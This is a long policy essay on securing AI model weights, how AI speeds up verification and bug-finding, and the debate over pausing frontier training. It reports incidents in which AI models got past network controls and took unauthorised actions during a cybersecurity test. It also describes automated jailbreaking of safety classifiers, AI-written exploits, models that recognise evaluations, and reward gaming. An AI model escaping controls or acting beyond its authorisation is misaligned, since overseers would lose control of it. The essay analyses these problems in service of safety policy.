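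OpenAI's own judgement has a mixed record. In August it decided that its training environments met the new standard, but within 23 days of restarting the large run, a model got past the network controls. OpenAI did respond to a fairly small escape by stopping all its most capable models, at a time when President Trump was telling reporters that the United States wouldn't be "putting on brakes". It said it expected to pause again as new problems emerged.

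In *What Also Happened*, Zvi gives OpenAI credit for that change. He considers its conduct before July highly negligent, but thinks it has since responded faster and taken the problems seriously. He also accuses it of disclosing incidents slowly and burying the news in Friday afternoon announcements. OpenAI has told dozens of outside organisations that its models may have bypassed their security or harmed their services, so the breach that prompted the first pause was far from the only one.

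Others think pausing after an incident is the wrong approach. David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, left the company and argued in October that AI developers aren't being "nearly careful enough". The News' *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* summarises his view that fixing problems as they appear will fail once AI agents can act on their own, and that developers need the layers of redundancy found in nuclear power plants and busy airports. California has sued OpenAI, alleging that its culture puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety, according to ITPro. Florida's attorney general asked a court to halt ChatGPT's development until the company has guardrails approved by a third party.

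Robinson's criticism fits the sequence of events better than OpenAI's description of itself as "pacing" its development. Both pauses began after a model had reached systems it shouldn't have. The damage was limited partly because of what the models happened to do once they had reached those systems. A developer can't count on the same luck with a model that is better at attacking computers.

### Keeping a model in and keeping a spy out

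OpenAI describes the new measures as changes to software, permissions and procedures. None of them needed a new building or a redesigned chip, so the company could finish them in weeks or months. Some, such as fewer standing privileges and tighter networks, also make theft harder because they restrict intruders as well as models.

But cutting a cluster off from the internet with software and network settings is not the same as an air gap. A wrong setting opened a path in September, which couldn't have happened on a truly separate network. OpenAI's conditions for restarting also didn't include staff vetting, supplier checks or shielded rooms. A state that had bribed an engineer with access to the weights would have had much the same access on October 1 as on September 20.

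## Can the lead times be shortened enough?

OpenAI could finish its new safeguards in weeks because most of them were software, and AI models now do much software work. The models may also be able to shorten the lead times for some of the slower safeguards. A developer can start the slow parts before it needs them, and a government can pay for safeguards that companies won't fund.

### Work that AI can do

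Anthropic's automated search for jailbreaks is the best example so far. Between April 20 and September 11, 2026, the company paid outsiders to get past the classifiers that stop its models from helping with biological weapons. It also ran an automated system on the same eight questions as the outsiders, against three generations of classifiers, for 24 comparisons in total. Anthropic reports that the system beat the best human entry in 23 of them and matched it in the other. The system took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties took weeks to months.

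Anthropic spent more than seven months on this project, but it can reuse the system on later classifiers. A test that used to add weeks or months to a schedule may now add two days. Anthropic ran and judged the comparison itself, though, and a system that is good at attacking biology classifiers might do worse elsewhere.

AI is also getting better at finding weaknesses in code. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes a test with 21 known logic bugs, places where a program breaks a rule it should follow. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one, Claude Opus 4.5 found five and Mythos 5.2 found 15. Some of that gain may come from memory, since recent models could recall most of the older bugs without seeing the code. Of the nine bugs that no model recalled, the three models found zero, one and five, respectively.

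The same method found a new flaw in Caliptra, a design for a chip's root of trust. The flaw could let the chip run unverified firmware. SL5 would depend on components like Caliptra. Engineers can correct such a flaw cheaply if they find it before the design goes to the factory, so AI could shorten part of the work on secure chips.

### What a security proof covers

Tests can find flaws in a program, but they can't show that none are left. Formal verification can show this, within limits, by using a mathematical proof that the program has a certain property, written so that another program can check it. The classic case is seL4, the core of a small operating system. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), verifying its 8,700 lines of code took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof.

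Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, explains that language models suit this work because the proof checker rejects any false step a model invents, and the model has to try again. Nobody has to read 200,000 lines of proof to know that it is valid.

In October 2026, Anthropic reported in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that Claude, in a project with the verification company Theorem, had written proofs for 123 open-source libraries. RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* describes the steps. The libraries already had fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of inputs to see whether it fails. Claude turned these tests into exact mathematical statements about 239 entry points, the places where outside data comes in. It then wrote proofs about the compiled machine code, and a separate program, Rocq, checked them. When a bug made a statement false,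 Claude could fix the bug and prove the corrected version.

One of the bugs, in an image decoder, appeared only with about 64 megabytes of input and more than 2 gigabytes of memory, which ordinary testing is unlikely to try. A proof covers every possible input at once. Testing them one by one would take too long even for 16-byte inputs, which have 2¹²⁸ possible values, about 3 × 10³⁸. A computer that tried a billion a second would need roughly 10²² years.

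A proof covers only the property in the statement it proves. Claude's proofs apply to single-threaded programs for RISC-V processors, in a model of the Linux operating system, with inputs up to a set size. They show that those programs won't crash in certain ways, but not that they give the right answers or run safely on another kind of processor. The seL4 proof was more ambitious because it showed that the code meets its full specification. Comparing Claude's 123 libraries with seL4's 20 person-years therefore exaggerates the speed-up, although the speed-up is clearly large.

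The software that a proved program runs on can also be faulty. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, by kirancodes, describes tests of a verified version of the compression library zlib. The tests found a memory error that the proof hadn't covered, in the Lean runtime, the software the program ran on.

Somebody also has to decide what to prove. In Anthropic's bug tests, Mythos 5 found eight of the 21 bugs by informal proof when it had to work out the rules from the code, and all 21 when researchers gave it the rules. Metz writes in *Cyber Defence* that designers can't foresee everything that will go wrong once people use a program. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* describes a case where mistakes in the trusted definitions weakened a theorem. The company found most of its problems only after building a tool to help people audit the work.

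One of the most useful proofs about model weights would show that no sequence of permitted chip operations can send them out. Before an AI could prove that, people would have to define exactly what counts as sending them out, including slow leaks through timing or power use.

### Finding is faster than fixing

Birchtree's *AI thinks different* quotes Amodei as writing in November that Anthropic had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Progress on other people's software has been slower. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reports that Anthropic had identified 5,087 vulnerabilities in 680 open-source projects but had confirmed patches for only 629, about one in eight.

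Control probably explains much of the difference, since a company can order its own engineers to fix something but can only ask an outside maintainer. The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude Mythos found over 10,000 major software vulnerabilities* reports that serious bugs took about two weeks to patch on average, and that some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down its reports. AI developers rely on a lot of outside software, so part of their own security has to wait for these maintainers.

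Someone also has to check what the AI finds. By May 22, outside firms had reviewed 1,900 of Mythos Preview's 23,019 candidate flaws, according to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026). About 91% of the 1,900 were real, though those reviewed may have been the most promising candidates. The model's severity ratings were much less reliable. Of eight published flaws it rated critical, only one kept that rating after review, because severity often depends on how a customer installs the software and who already has access to it.

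The effect on a whole project follows from a simple formula. If AI does a share s of the work k times as fast, and the rest takes as long as before, a lead time of L becomes

L × (1 − s + s/k).

The table applies this to a 24-month safeguard whose steps have to happen one after another.

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | New lead time if that share goes 10 times as fast | New lead time if that share takes no time at all |
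|---|---|---|
| 25% | 18.6 months | 18 months |
| 50% | 13.2 months | 12 months |
| 75% | 7.8 months | 6 months |
| 90% | 4.6 months | 2.4 months |

Once AI does its share of a project ten times as fast, speeding it up further hardly shortens the work. Any further savings then depend mainly on how much of the project AI can do.

AI can do nearly all the work of a jailbreak test. Much of the time needed for a secure data centre goes on construction, deliveries and inspections, and although AI can improve the plans, it can't make concrete set faster. A chip designed by AI still has to be manufactured. AI can sort an applicant's records, but investigators have to interview referees and someone has to take responsibility for the decision. Novices in an uplift study need weeks to learn laboratory work, however quickly AI analyses the results.

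The hypothetical 40-month security project described earlier would still take 28 months because of the buildings, even if the 18 months of chip design were eliminated.

### Attackers get faster too

Anthropic had its models try to turn 50 known flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine into working attacks, with five attempts at each. According to Help Net Security, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in two of its 250 attempts and Mythos Preview in 181. The test was easier than a real attack because someone had already found the flaws and the researchers had removed some of Firefox's defences. Anthropic also used AI to turn a known flaw in Linux into full control of a machine in less than a day, for under $2,000.

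RAND assumed that an SL2 attacker has several weeks and $10,000. If AI lets that attacker do what once took a professional team, the defences a company spends two years building to reach SL3 may no longer stop every attacker they were meant to stop. The Decoder's *US Cyber Command races to deploy AI on top-secret networks* reports Anthropic's estimate from the spring of 2026 that tools comparable to Mythos could be widely available in six to 24 months. That would be between late 2026 and mid-2028, while developers are still building their defences.

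Defenders also have less time to patch. Researchers usually keep a new flaw private for 90 days or until a patch is ready, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic plans to use a 30-day period for serious flaws from January 2027. The shorter period gives maintainers a reason to hurry, but attackers will learn about any of these flaws still unpatched after 30 days.

Proofs have an advantage here, because a valid proof stays valid when attackers improve. Better hacking tools also weaken physical isolation less than they weaken software filters. AI may therefore make defences that take longer to build relatively more valuable, even while it speeds up the others.

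### Preparing the slow parts early

Nevo recommends optionality, in which a developer prepares the slow parts of SL5 in advance so that it can put all of SL5 in place quickly if necessary. The SL5 Task Force aims for full implementation six months after the decision, though the Institute for Security and Technology earlier described the aim as three to six months.

The draft standard's long-lead requirements imply a division of labour something like this:

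| Area | Before the decision | During the six months |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings | Shielded rooms, secure entrances and protected cable routes | Final inspection and stricter entry rules |
| Chips | Accelerators that can deny the host access to their memory | Switching on the protections and loading signed code |
| Network | Hardware limits on outgoing data, and tested replacements for internet services | Cutting outside connections and moving the weights |
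| Staff | Enough people with the highest level of vetting | Removing everyone else's access |
| Suppliers | Approved suppliers and traced components | Checking the latest deliveries |

The middle column contains nearly all the expensive items and some that are easy to overlook. A red zone, for example, needs two people with the highest level of vetting at all times. Covering two posts for all 168 hours of a week takes 336 hours of work, which requires at least nine people on 40-hour weeks, not counting cover for illness and holidays. A company with several sites would need that many at each, in addition to the researchers who work there.

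Nobody has yet tested the six-month aim at full scale. OpenAI took weeks to isolate its training systems and still left a gap. SL5 involves many more changes, so a company would need to practise the switch, perhaps on one small cluster at a time. Preparation also goes out of date as vetted people leave, checks at the highest level expire after 13 months, and new chips replace the ones that engineers tested.

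Developers could afford to prepare more than they do now. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) estimates that America's biggest technology companies will spend about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026 alone. If full-scale SL5 sites cost $30 billion, a figure chosen to fit Nevo's "tens of billions", that would be about 4.5% of that year's spending. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* argues that companies sometimes have to include security features at the outset or not at all. For every ordinary data centre built now, adding those features later may therefore be impossible, or at least much more expensive.

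A company may still decide not to pay for early preparation. Suppose, using invented figures, that preparing early costs $3 billion and shortens the wait from 40 months to six, and that each month of waiting costs the company $500 million. Preparing then saves 34 × $0.5 billion = $17 billion if the company turns out to need SL5, so it pays off if the chance of needing SL5 is above about 18%. But a company that expects to train the model with or without SL5 has no delay to avoid, so the $3 billion buys only protection from theft. A credible requirement to have SL5 would therefore make early preparation more attractive, even years before the requirement applied.

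### If the decision comes late

Optionality shortens the time needed after a decision, but a developer still has to make that decision. If the developer waits until a model has crossed the threshold, the model will have weaker protection for at least six months, unless the developer stops using it and deletes or locks away the weights.

A developer that has prepared nothing has two partial remedies. One is to adopt the 262 controls in RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026), which a company can put in place within six to 12 months. They cover 31 of the more feasible ways of stealing weights and would fill the gap Anthropic has acknowledged in its defenses against its own staff, but they aren't meant to stop a major state.

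The other remedy is to move a finished model somewhere much safer. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) concludes that companies or governments could use proven technology to build SL5 sites today, provided the sites only run models and don't train them. The sites would use data diodes, which let information flow in only one direction, and formal proofs for the most critical parts. They are feasible now because their software is fixed, their connections are limited and few people may enter. These restrictions suit an emergency, a pilot or national security work, but not ordinary research.

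A developer might move a model that turns out to be more dangerous than expected to a secure inference site. This wouldn't protect the weights during training or undo an earlier theft. The site also has to exist before the move, so preparation has to start early, as it does for the other safeguards.

### What a government could add

In 2025, Nevo proposed a national security programme that the White House would coordinate across agencies over two to three years. Some of the work would speed up what companies already do. Defence researchers would develop ways to rewrite insecure software and verify it, and agencies would release anti-tamper technology that the government has kept to itself. Commerce officials would trace the suppliers of AI hardware and might stockpile critical components, as the country does with oil.

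Other parts need powers that companies don't have. Every three months, the NSA, US Cyber Command and the CIA would test important AI systems by attacking them, using unknown software flaws, break-ins, deception and the credentials of real insiders. No commercial tester can fully imitate a state, so these exercises would give better evidence of a company's security than any checklist. Government help with screening could address one of the biggest doubts about SL5, whether a private company can detect a foreign spy. Nuclear power is a precedent for special employment rules.

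For buildings, Nevo proposes a feasibility study, then small pilot sites that run models but don't train them, and then full-scale sites costing tens of billions of dollars. The government would own the full-scale sites and operate them with private partners, as it does with the Department of Energy's national laboratories. This order makes sense because a mistake in a pilot costs much less than one in a finished data centre. But it means the largest sites start last, and the proposal gives no completion date for them.

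The government has since taken some of the administrative steps. Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) reports that a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, directed agencies to draw up a roadmap for high-security computing and form security partnerships with companies. NIST's *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), a draft from the American standards agency, identifies threats and gaps in protection and makes basic recommendations. Companies don't have to follow the draft, but Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security* (2026) says a final version could end up in government contracts. A NIST workshop programme also included talks on SL5 and on RAND's SL3 standard.

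The NSA and Cyber Command set up a task force in 2026 to work out how to run commercial AI models on the most secret government networks. The work could produce useful experience with isolated systems, but it is meant to let the government use the models, and it doesn't secure the companies that train them.

There has been much less construction. By August 27, the Department of Energy had picked four federal sites for data centres, and a contractor was negotiating a lease at the Savannah River nuclear site in South Carolina. Wilson Center found no completed data centres attributable to the plan, and nothing in its audit corresponds to Nevo's quarterly attack exercises or a funded full-scale SL5 site. Some security work may be secret, but on the public record the country is still mostly writing documents one year into a period of two to three years.

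### Setting the dates side by side

Three dates for automated AI research now fall before or near the SL5 Task Force's target. Anthropic considers early 2027 plausible. The *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicts that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will likely arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. OpenAI is aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

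The Task Force's target of "2028/2029" means SL5 could become available in either year. The table shows how late it would be in each case, taking "early 2027" to mean the end of March.

| Forecast or aim | SL5 available at the start of 2028 | SL5 available at the end of 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, early 2027 | 9 months late | 33 months late |
| AI Futures Project, during 2027 | up to 12 months late | 24 to 36 months late |
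| OpenAI, March 2028 | 3 months early | 21 months late |

If "available" means only that a company could start the six-month switch, each gap grows by six months unless the company decides in advance to switch. Even OpenAI's date would then come before the best-case date for SL5.

Anthropic's date is a possibility, OpenAI's is a goal, and only the AI Futures Project says what it thinks is likely. Both companies also benefit when investors expect rapid progress. The AI Futures Project bases its forecast mainly on an estimate that AI is already speeding up one company's research. It moved its dates sharply in a single update and could later reverse that change. Previously, even its fastest-moving forecaster put the chance of such an AI before 2029 at only 50%.

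If the forecasts are right, developers will train and use the first AI researchers without SL5, though there is time for some lesser protections. A company that began RAND's SL3 controls in December 2026 would finish between June and December 2027, and Anthropic's hardening work is due in July. Automated researchers could then help design better defences, but by the time those defences arrived, a theft could already have done much of its damage, and the buildings and chips would still take time. Anthropic's position is even harder because it has already declared its research threshold met and its roadmap gives no date for SL4.

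If the forecasts are two years too early, whether the project finishes in time depends on when it starts. Anthropic's forecast of early 2027 would become early 2029. If the 40-month project started in December 2026, it would finish in April 2030, a year too late. The 28-month version, in which AI does the chip design, would finish in April 2029, almost on time. A developer that waited the extra two years for clearer evidence before starting would finish too late with either version.

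## Should training wait until the safeguards are ready?

If the forecasts for automated research are even roughly right, developers will have to either train such models without SL5 or wait for it. Most people on both sides of this debate think today's safeguards are inadequate, but they disagree about what a company or country would gain by stopping.

### The case for waiting

A developer can end a delay at any time, but it can't take back a stolen model, which may also become more dangerous after the theft. For that reason, Karnofsky wrote in *We're Not Ready* that he thought even a model slightly larger than the best models of 2023 would add noticeably to the risk.

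A firm requirement also gives a company a reason to build the safeguard. Karnofsky has since supplied some of the best evidence for this, although he now opposes promises to pause unilaterally. He joined Anthropic in January 2025 and led the rewrite of its policy. He believes the old policy, or something very like it, was necessary for Anthropic to make its models as hard to jailbreak as they are. Researchers prioritized the classifiers because the policy created pressure to have them. Many other teams then had to help by cutting running costs, handling customers' complaints and making sure partner companies used the same classifiers.

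The pressure worked less well on security against states. Karnofsky recalls that this goal felt daunting and abstract, and that staff could either try long shots that would probably fail or make ordinary improvements and hope the deadline didn't arrive soon. He also felt enormous pressure to find that models were still below the threshold. A requirement seems to speed up work that people know how to do, but it tempts a company to change the measurement when nobody knows how to meet it.

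Waiting would also harm people outside the company. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. He sells AI, and the estimate is very optimistic, but if it is even partly right, a two-year delay would lead to many preventable deaths. The harm would be smaller if researchers could get much of the benefit from existing models, which would stay in use during a pause on training.

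### How much does theft matter?

Karnofsky still considers securing model weights extremely important, but he is no longer sure it should be the top security priority. He worries that Anthropic's focus on it drew effort away from many small, dull fixes that would protect against more kinds of attack. thezvi takes him to mean that Anthropic shouldn't slow down merely because it can't prevent theft of its models' weights, even once those models can automate research, and finds this position alarming.

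The answer depends partly on who might steal the model. According to WPXI, Amodei thinks American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If the lead is nine months, China has a 30% chance of stealing the next model, and a theft would wipe out the whole lead, then the expected loss is 0.3 × 9 = 2.7 months. A company that cared only about its lead shouldn't wait longer than that to remove the danger, since each month of waiting is certain to lose a month of the lead.

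That calculation leaves out the risk that a thief might publish the weights, or that a stolen model able to do AI research might put the thief well ahead. If Chinese developers also stopped, waiting would not shrink the lead.

### Waiting only at a threshold

Christiano wrote in October 2023 that an immediate pause would probably be the safest course in an ideal world. But he thought a developer could defensibly continue if it had a good plan for noticing and responding when the risk rose, because the risk was still fairly low. He guessed that very good responsible scaling policies could cut the risk perhaps tenfold. He added that a private company could hardly call itself responsible if it caused even a 1% risk of human extinction.

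Karnofsky's ideal at the time was a stricter policy. He wanted a worldwide pause, backed by regulation, on making AI generally more capable, building more of the chips most useful for large training runs, and doing research that makes training more efficient. The pause would lift when people knew how to go a little further with negligible risk, then return before the next uncertain step. He thought this cycle should plausibly last for decades.

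Both men backed conditional pauses because far more people could agree to them. Karnofsky thought the most valuable step was to establish that a pause might be necessary and that developers should prepare for one. People could revise the conditions later.

Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic who helped draft its first policy, went further and called such policies "pauses done right". He argued that anyone who wants a temporary pause must have a condition for ending it in mind, and should ask companies and governments to adopt that condition. A pause with no such condition would be a permanent stop, which he sympathised with but thought unrealistic. He also expected companies to accept limits on future models more readily than limits on products they were already selling.

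Under Hubinger's plan, a developer close to building models that might be able to seize control would have to show that it understood their inner workings well enough to rule out hidden deception. If it couldn't, it would have to stop building larger models and move people to interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Governments would turn the companies' voluntary rules into law, which he thought they would find easy once all but a few companies had signed up.

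One reader objected that demanding concrete conditions before the science exists pushes people to measure whatever is easy to measure. A long list of passed tests can then make a field look as if it understands something that it doesn't. Hubinger replied that useful tests of capability already existed, that he had openly left the tests of safety unspecified, and that every hopeful plan depends on solving some open problem. That is fair, but if nobody develops the safety tests, his conditional pause becomes the permanent stop he considered unrealistic. A company that promised to pause because the pause seemed far off may also want to drop the promise when it has to stop training.

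### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic has faced most of these difficulties with its own policy. In 2023 the company said it would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its safeguards fell behind.

| Version | What Anthropic said about waiting | The way out |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | It would pause if it couldn't meet the safety procedures for the next level of capability. | An extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe |
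| October 2024 | It would not train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. | A rival passing a threshold, or about to, without equivalent safeguards |
| May 2025 | The promise stayed, but the ASL-3 security standard no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders. | As before |
| February 2026 (3.0) | It has public safety goals, and delays development only in certain situations that depend on its competitors. | Anthropic can revise the goals. |

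If Anthropic used the 2024 exception to lower its safeguards because of a rival, it would have to acknowledge the overall danger, including the danger from its own models, and put significant effort into persuading the US government to act.

Anthropic amended the standard in May 2025, the same month it activated its ASL-3 protections. Karnofsky says that people had understood the standard in two ways. Some thought it meant that even a skilled employee with authorised access to the weights shouldn't be able to steal them, which he considers unrealistic in the time the company had. Others thought such employees were outside its scope, and Anthropic adopted that reading. He may be right about feasibility, but when a safeguard was going to be late, Anthropic narrowed the requirement and kept its schedule, as critics of voluntary policies had expected.

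Williams and Freund explain that before Version 3.0, Anthropic started from strong safeguards and could weaken them if competitors had weaker ones. Under Version 3.0, it starts from weaker safeguards and strengthens them if competitors strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead. It also promises to make a significant effort to match a rival's better safeguards if the cost is similar.

Karnofsky's main defence is that Anthropic could not have kept the old promise. Its leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the next thresholds within two years. He saw no way to have security against states by then without pausing, possibly for years, or restricting its models so heavily that the effect would be much the same. He doesn't think a pause by Anthropic alone would have helped, because some companies close behind would have treated it as an opportunity.

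He also doubts that a pause would have served as a warning, because the evidence of risk was in what he calls a grey zone. Anthropic switched on its ASL-3 protections when it could no longer show that the biological risk was low. More than nine months later, after a well-funded randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. A company that stopped in that zone might seem to have raised a false alarm. He now prefers goals that are ambitious but achievable, and compares this to a runner trying to beat a personal best instead of the world record.

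Williams and Freund disliked the change at first, but came to think it was better for Anthropic to be honest about its constraints than to retain a promise it would break. If Anthropic had retained the promise and relied on the exception, it would have had a reason to argue that it was adding little risk even when it wasn't. They still think dropping the promise makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They wish it had guaranteed minimum staffing or spending for its safety goals, which would have cost relatively little. They also fear that other companies will copy the weaker promises without the new reporting.

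thezvi agrees that Anthropic was right to admit that it wouldn't keep the promise. His complaint is that people had relied on it. Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion forum LessWrong, says that Anthropic employees told him on more than a dozen occasions that the policy bound the company. Some said that they were ready to pause if they couldn't withstand state-backed hackers. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who supports the new version, accepts that many staff made the early promises sound more ironclad than they were, and counts himself among those who acted poorly. The damage may extend beyond Anthropic, because companies and governments will find it harder to rely on one another's promises in any future agreement to slow down.

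thezvi also objects that Anthropic has given up the machinery that would keep it physically able to pause. A company that never expects to stop has little reason to work out how it would do so.

Nolan (2026) reports that a few months later Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks, after two incidents came to light in late July. In one of them, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a British government cybersecurity test. The news of the pause came at the start of September and is hard to reconcile with the company's argument in August that its guardrails made a pause unnecessary. Karnofsky had predicted that no frontier developer would slow down significantly by itself because of a policy like Anthropic's. So far he is right about the cause, since Anthropic and OpenAI both stopped after incidents, not because a model had crossed a published threshold. In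 April, thezvi promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period and gave up something important to do so. It is debatable whether a few weeks in the summer and six more in the winter would count.

### If one developer waits alone

Suppose that each of five developers has a 4% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, independently of the others. The figures are invented. The chance that at least one of them does so is

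1 − 0.96⁵, or about 18.5%.

If one company stops, the total risk falls to 1 − 0.96⁴, or about 15.1%. If the other four then hurry to take its customers, and the risk from each rises from 4% to 5%, the total goes back to 18.5%. The company most likely to stop is probably also the most careful. If its own risk was only 1%, the total started at 15.9%, and stopping lowers it by less than one percentage point.

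Each developer can do this calculation and decide to continue, although the risk would fall to zero if all five stopped. This is a prisoner's dilemma if each company would prefer a general halt but would gain by breaking it. Karnofsky says AI doesn't fit that description, because he thinks some companies would want to race even if the others stopped. If he is right, trust and good examples won't be enough, and someone would have to force those companies to stop.

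Amodei calls pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons include the risk that authoritarian states build powerful AI first, the benefits of AI, and his belief that people can build it safely. He promises that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. thezvi replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that America's lead makes the worry about China manageable, and that Amodei doesn't explain why he thinks Anthropic can build such systems safely or would notice if it couldn't. thezvi wants him to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant country and company joined it. Amodei's answer would be useful because an international agreement would address only his concern about authoritarian states.

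### The computing overhang

Capacity for progress can also build up during a pause. If a government bans only large training runs, factories keep making chips and researchers keep finding better methods. If effective compute grew ninefold a year, a rate Anthropic uses as an illustration, the first training run after a two-year ban could be 81 times as large as the last one before it. People call this stored-up capacity an overhang. *We’re Not Ready* warned that the end of a partial pause might bring extraordinarily fast progress and a more intense international race. Christiano had a similar concern about a pause limited to Western countries, which might also push AI development to places with laxer rules.

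But developers would have reached the same 81-fold increase by the same date without the ban, so the overhang alone doesn't leave the world worse off than if nobody had paused. People do lose the chance to study the models in between. A government could restore much of that chance by lifting the limit gradually. If it allowed a threefold increase every three months, developers would need four steps, or a year, to use up the 81-fold increase (3⁴ = 81). Christiano suggested limiting the growth of training compute partly to reduce the risk of surprises. A ban might also slow chip production by making chips less profitable. One reader of his post noted that AI Impacts, a research group, had looked for historical examples of such an overhang and found none.

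Restricting chips as well would deal with the hardware directly, but a reader of *We're Not Ready* estimated that a restriction strict enough to support a pause of more than ten years would effectively dismantle companies like Nvidia and seriously hurt TSMC, the leading chip manufacturer. Another reader replied that the damage would depend on the details, since the same companies might sell the technology for monitoring how people use chips.

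Karnofsky thought even a partial pause could be worthwhile. In 2023 he said he would probably welcome an American law against training runs larger than the largest at the time, even without limits on chips or international enforcement, because it would show other countries how seriously America took the danger. He would have opposed a pause by executive order that the next president was likely to cancel, though he had little confidence in either judgement.

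### Would developers use the time?

Amodei thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023 because developers couldn't have done much with the time. Models were too weak to act coherently in the world or deceive anyone in any significant way, so studying them would have taught researchers little about the dangers of advanced AI. He now calls current models an almost endless gold mine of insight. He thinks spending an extra year or two on alignment before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the risk.

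This is a good argument about alignment, but it doesn't apply to most security work. Developers didn't need a more capable model to shield a building, vet staff or ask a chip maker for better memory protection. Those that had paused training in 2023, or had started this work then without pausing, would be closer to finishing it now.

Some evidence suggests that larger models behave better. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports figures from Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, for four recent Claude models. Anthropic's automated misalignment score falls as the underlying pretrained model gets larger, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan cautions that models have also become more aware of being evaluated, so some of the improvement may exist only in tests.

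Even if capable models help with safety research, developers can use the ones they already have while they hold back the next. Anthropic has begun to try this on a small scale. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research on making future models more capable, but may use it for alignment and security. Tech Trenches objects that the two kinds of work overlap and that Anthropic itself decides where to draw the line.

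Anthropic's summer stoppage is the best evidence of how a company would use a pause. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), the company moved about 150 product engineers to its security, reliability and privacy teams. It also assigned pretraining researchers to security and safeguards work, and its product teams stopped developing new features. Each reassigned team had to meet specific security criteria before its members could return to their old jobs.

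That is what supporters of a firm requirement would predict, and the exit criteria tied the end of the reassignment to results instead of a date. But Anthropic chose work that its existing staff could do within weeks. A two-year pause would need a different plan, because product engineers can't pour concrete or design accelerators, and many would have little to do while builders and chip makers worked. Investors would also have to keep funding a company whose products were falling behind.

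### Agreeing on a limit

A common limit would let companies wait without falling behind their competitors. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in June that Anthropic thought it would be good for the world to be able to slow or temporarily pause AI development. OpenAI argued that democratic governments, not companies acting alone, should decide the rules. In September, Amodei proposed that AI companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits to unchecked progress. He noted that some forms of coordination would be legally difficult without government support.

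OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, made a more specific proposal on November 22. As The Standard's *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* describes it, developers would agree not to cross certain limits until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. The limits would rest partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. If a model gave probabilities p₁ to p_N to the N tokens that actually came next, then

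loss = −(ln p₁ + … + ln p_N) / N, and perplexity = e^loss.

A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4. If that probability rises to one in two, the perplexity falls to 2.

Eight days later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, set out two principles in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. The first is that there should be limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, and that these limits can move as safeguards and human abilities improve. The second is that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each limit. Altman and Brockman cited OpenAI's September pause as a reason for common standards, since it had put the company at a competitive disadvantage and OpenAI didn't know whether other companies were being equally careful.

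This is close to the conditional pause of 2023, with every developer under the same condition. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) notes that Pachocki hasn't settled what the milestone is, how to measure it or who would verify it. Altman and Brockman want the condition for passing the first limit to focus on whether people can monitor the models. Unless the companies add a security condition, a developer could meet the monitoring condition even if a state could still steal its model's weights.

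Kaplan replied on December 4 by publishing Anthropic's own pretraining figures and arguing that they make a poor limit. Reinforcement learning can make a model much more capable without changing its pretraining loss. IT之家 gives his comparison of four OpenAI models, which he scored on Anthropic's internal version of an index of general capability:

| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability score (higher is better) |
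|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Kaplan also expects developers to game the measure. A limit on pretraining alone would push them towards more reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to raise its score instead of doing what people want. Limits on computing power have a similar weakness. A training threshold of 10²⁶ operations would have missed most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026.

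These objections are strong against using perplexity alone, but Altman and Brockman propose using it alongside other evaluations. thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* presents OpenAI data showing little progress in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 and a great deal since. The measure may therefore be more informative about the newest models than about those in Kaplan's table. Kaplan also concedes that models with stronger pretraining can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. That makes them harder to monitor, which is the danger OpenAI wants the first limit to address.

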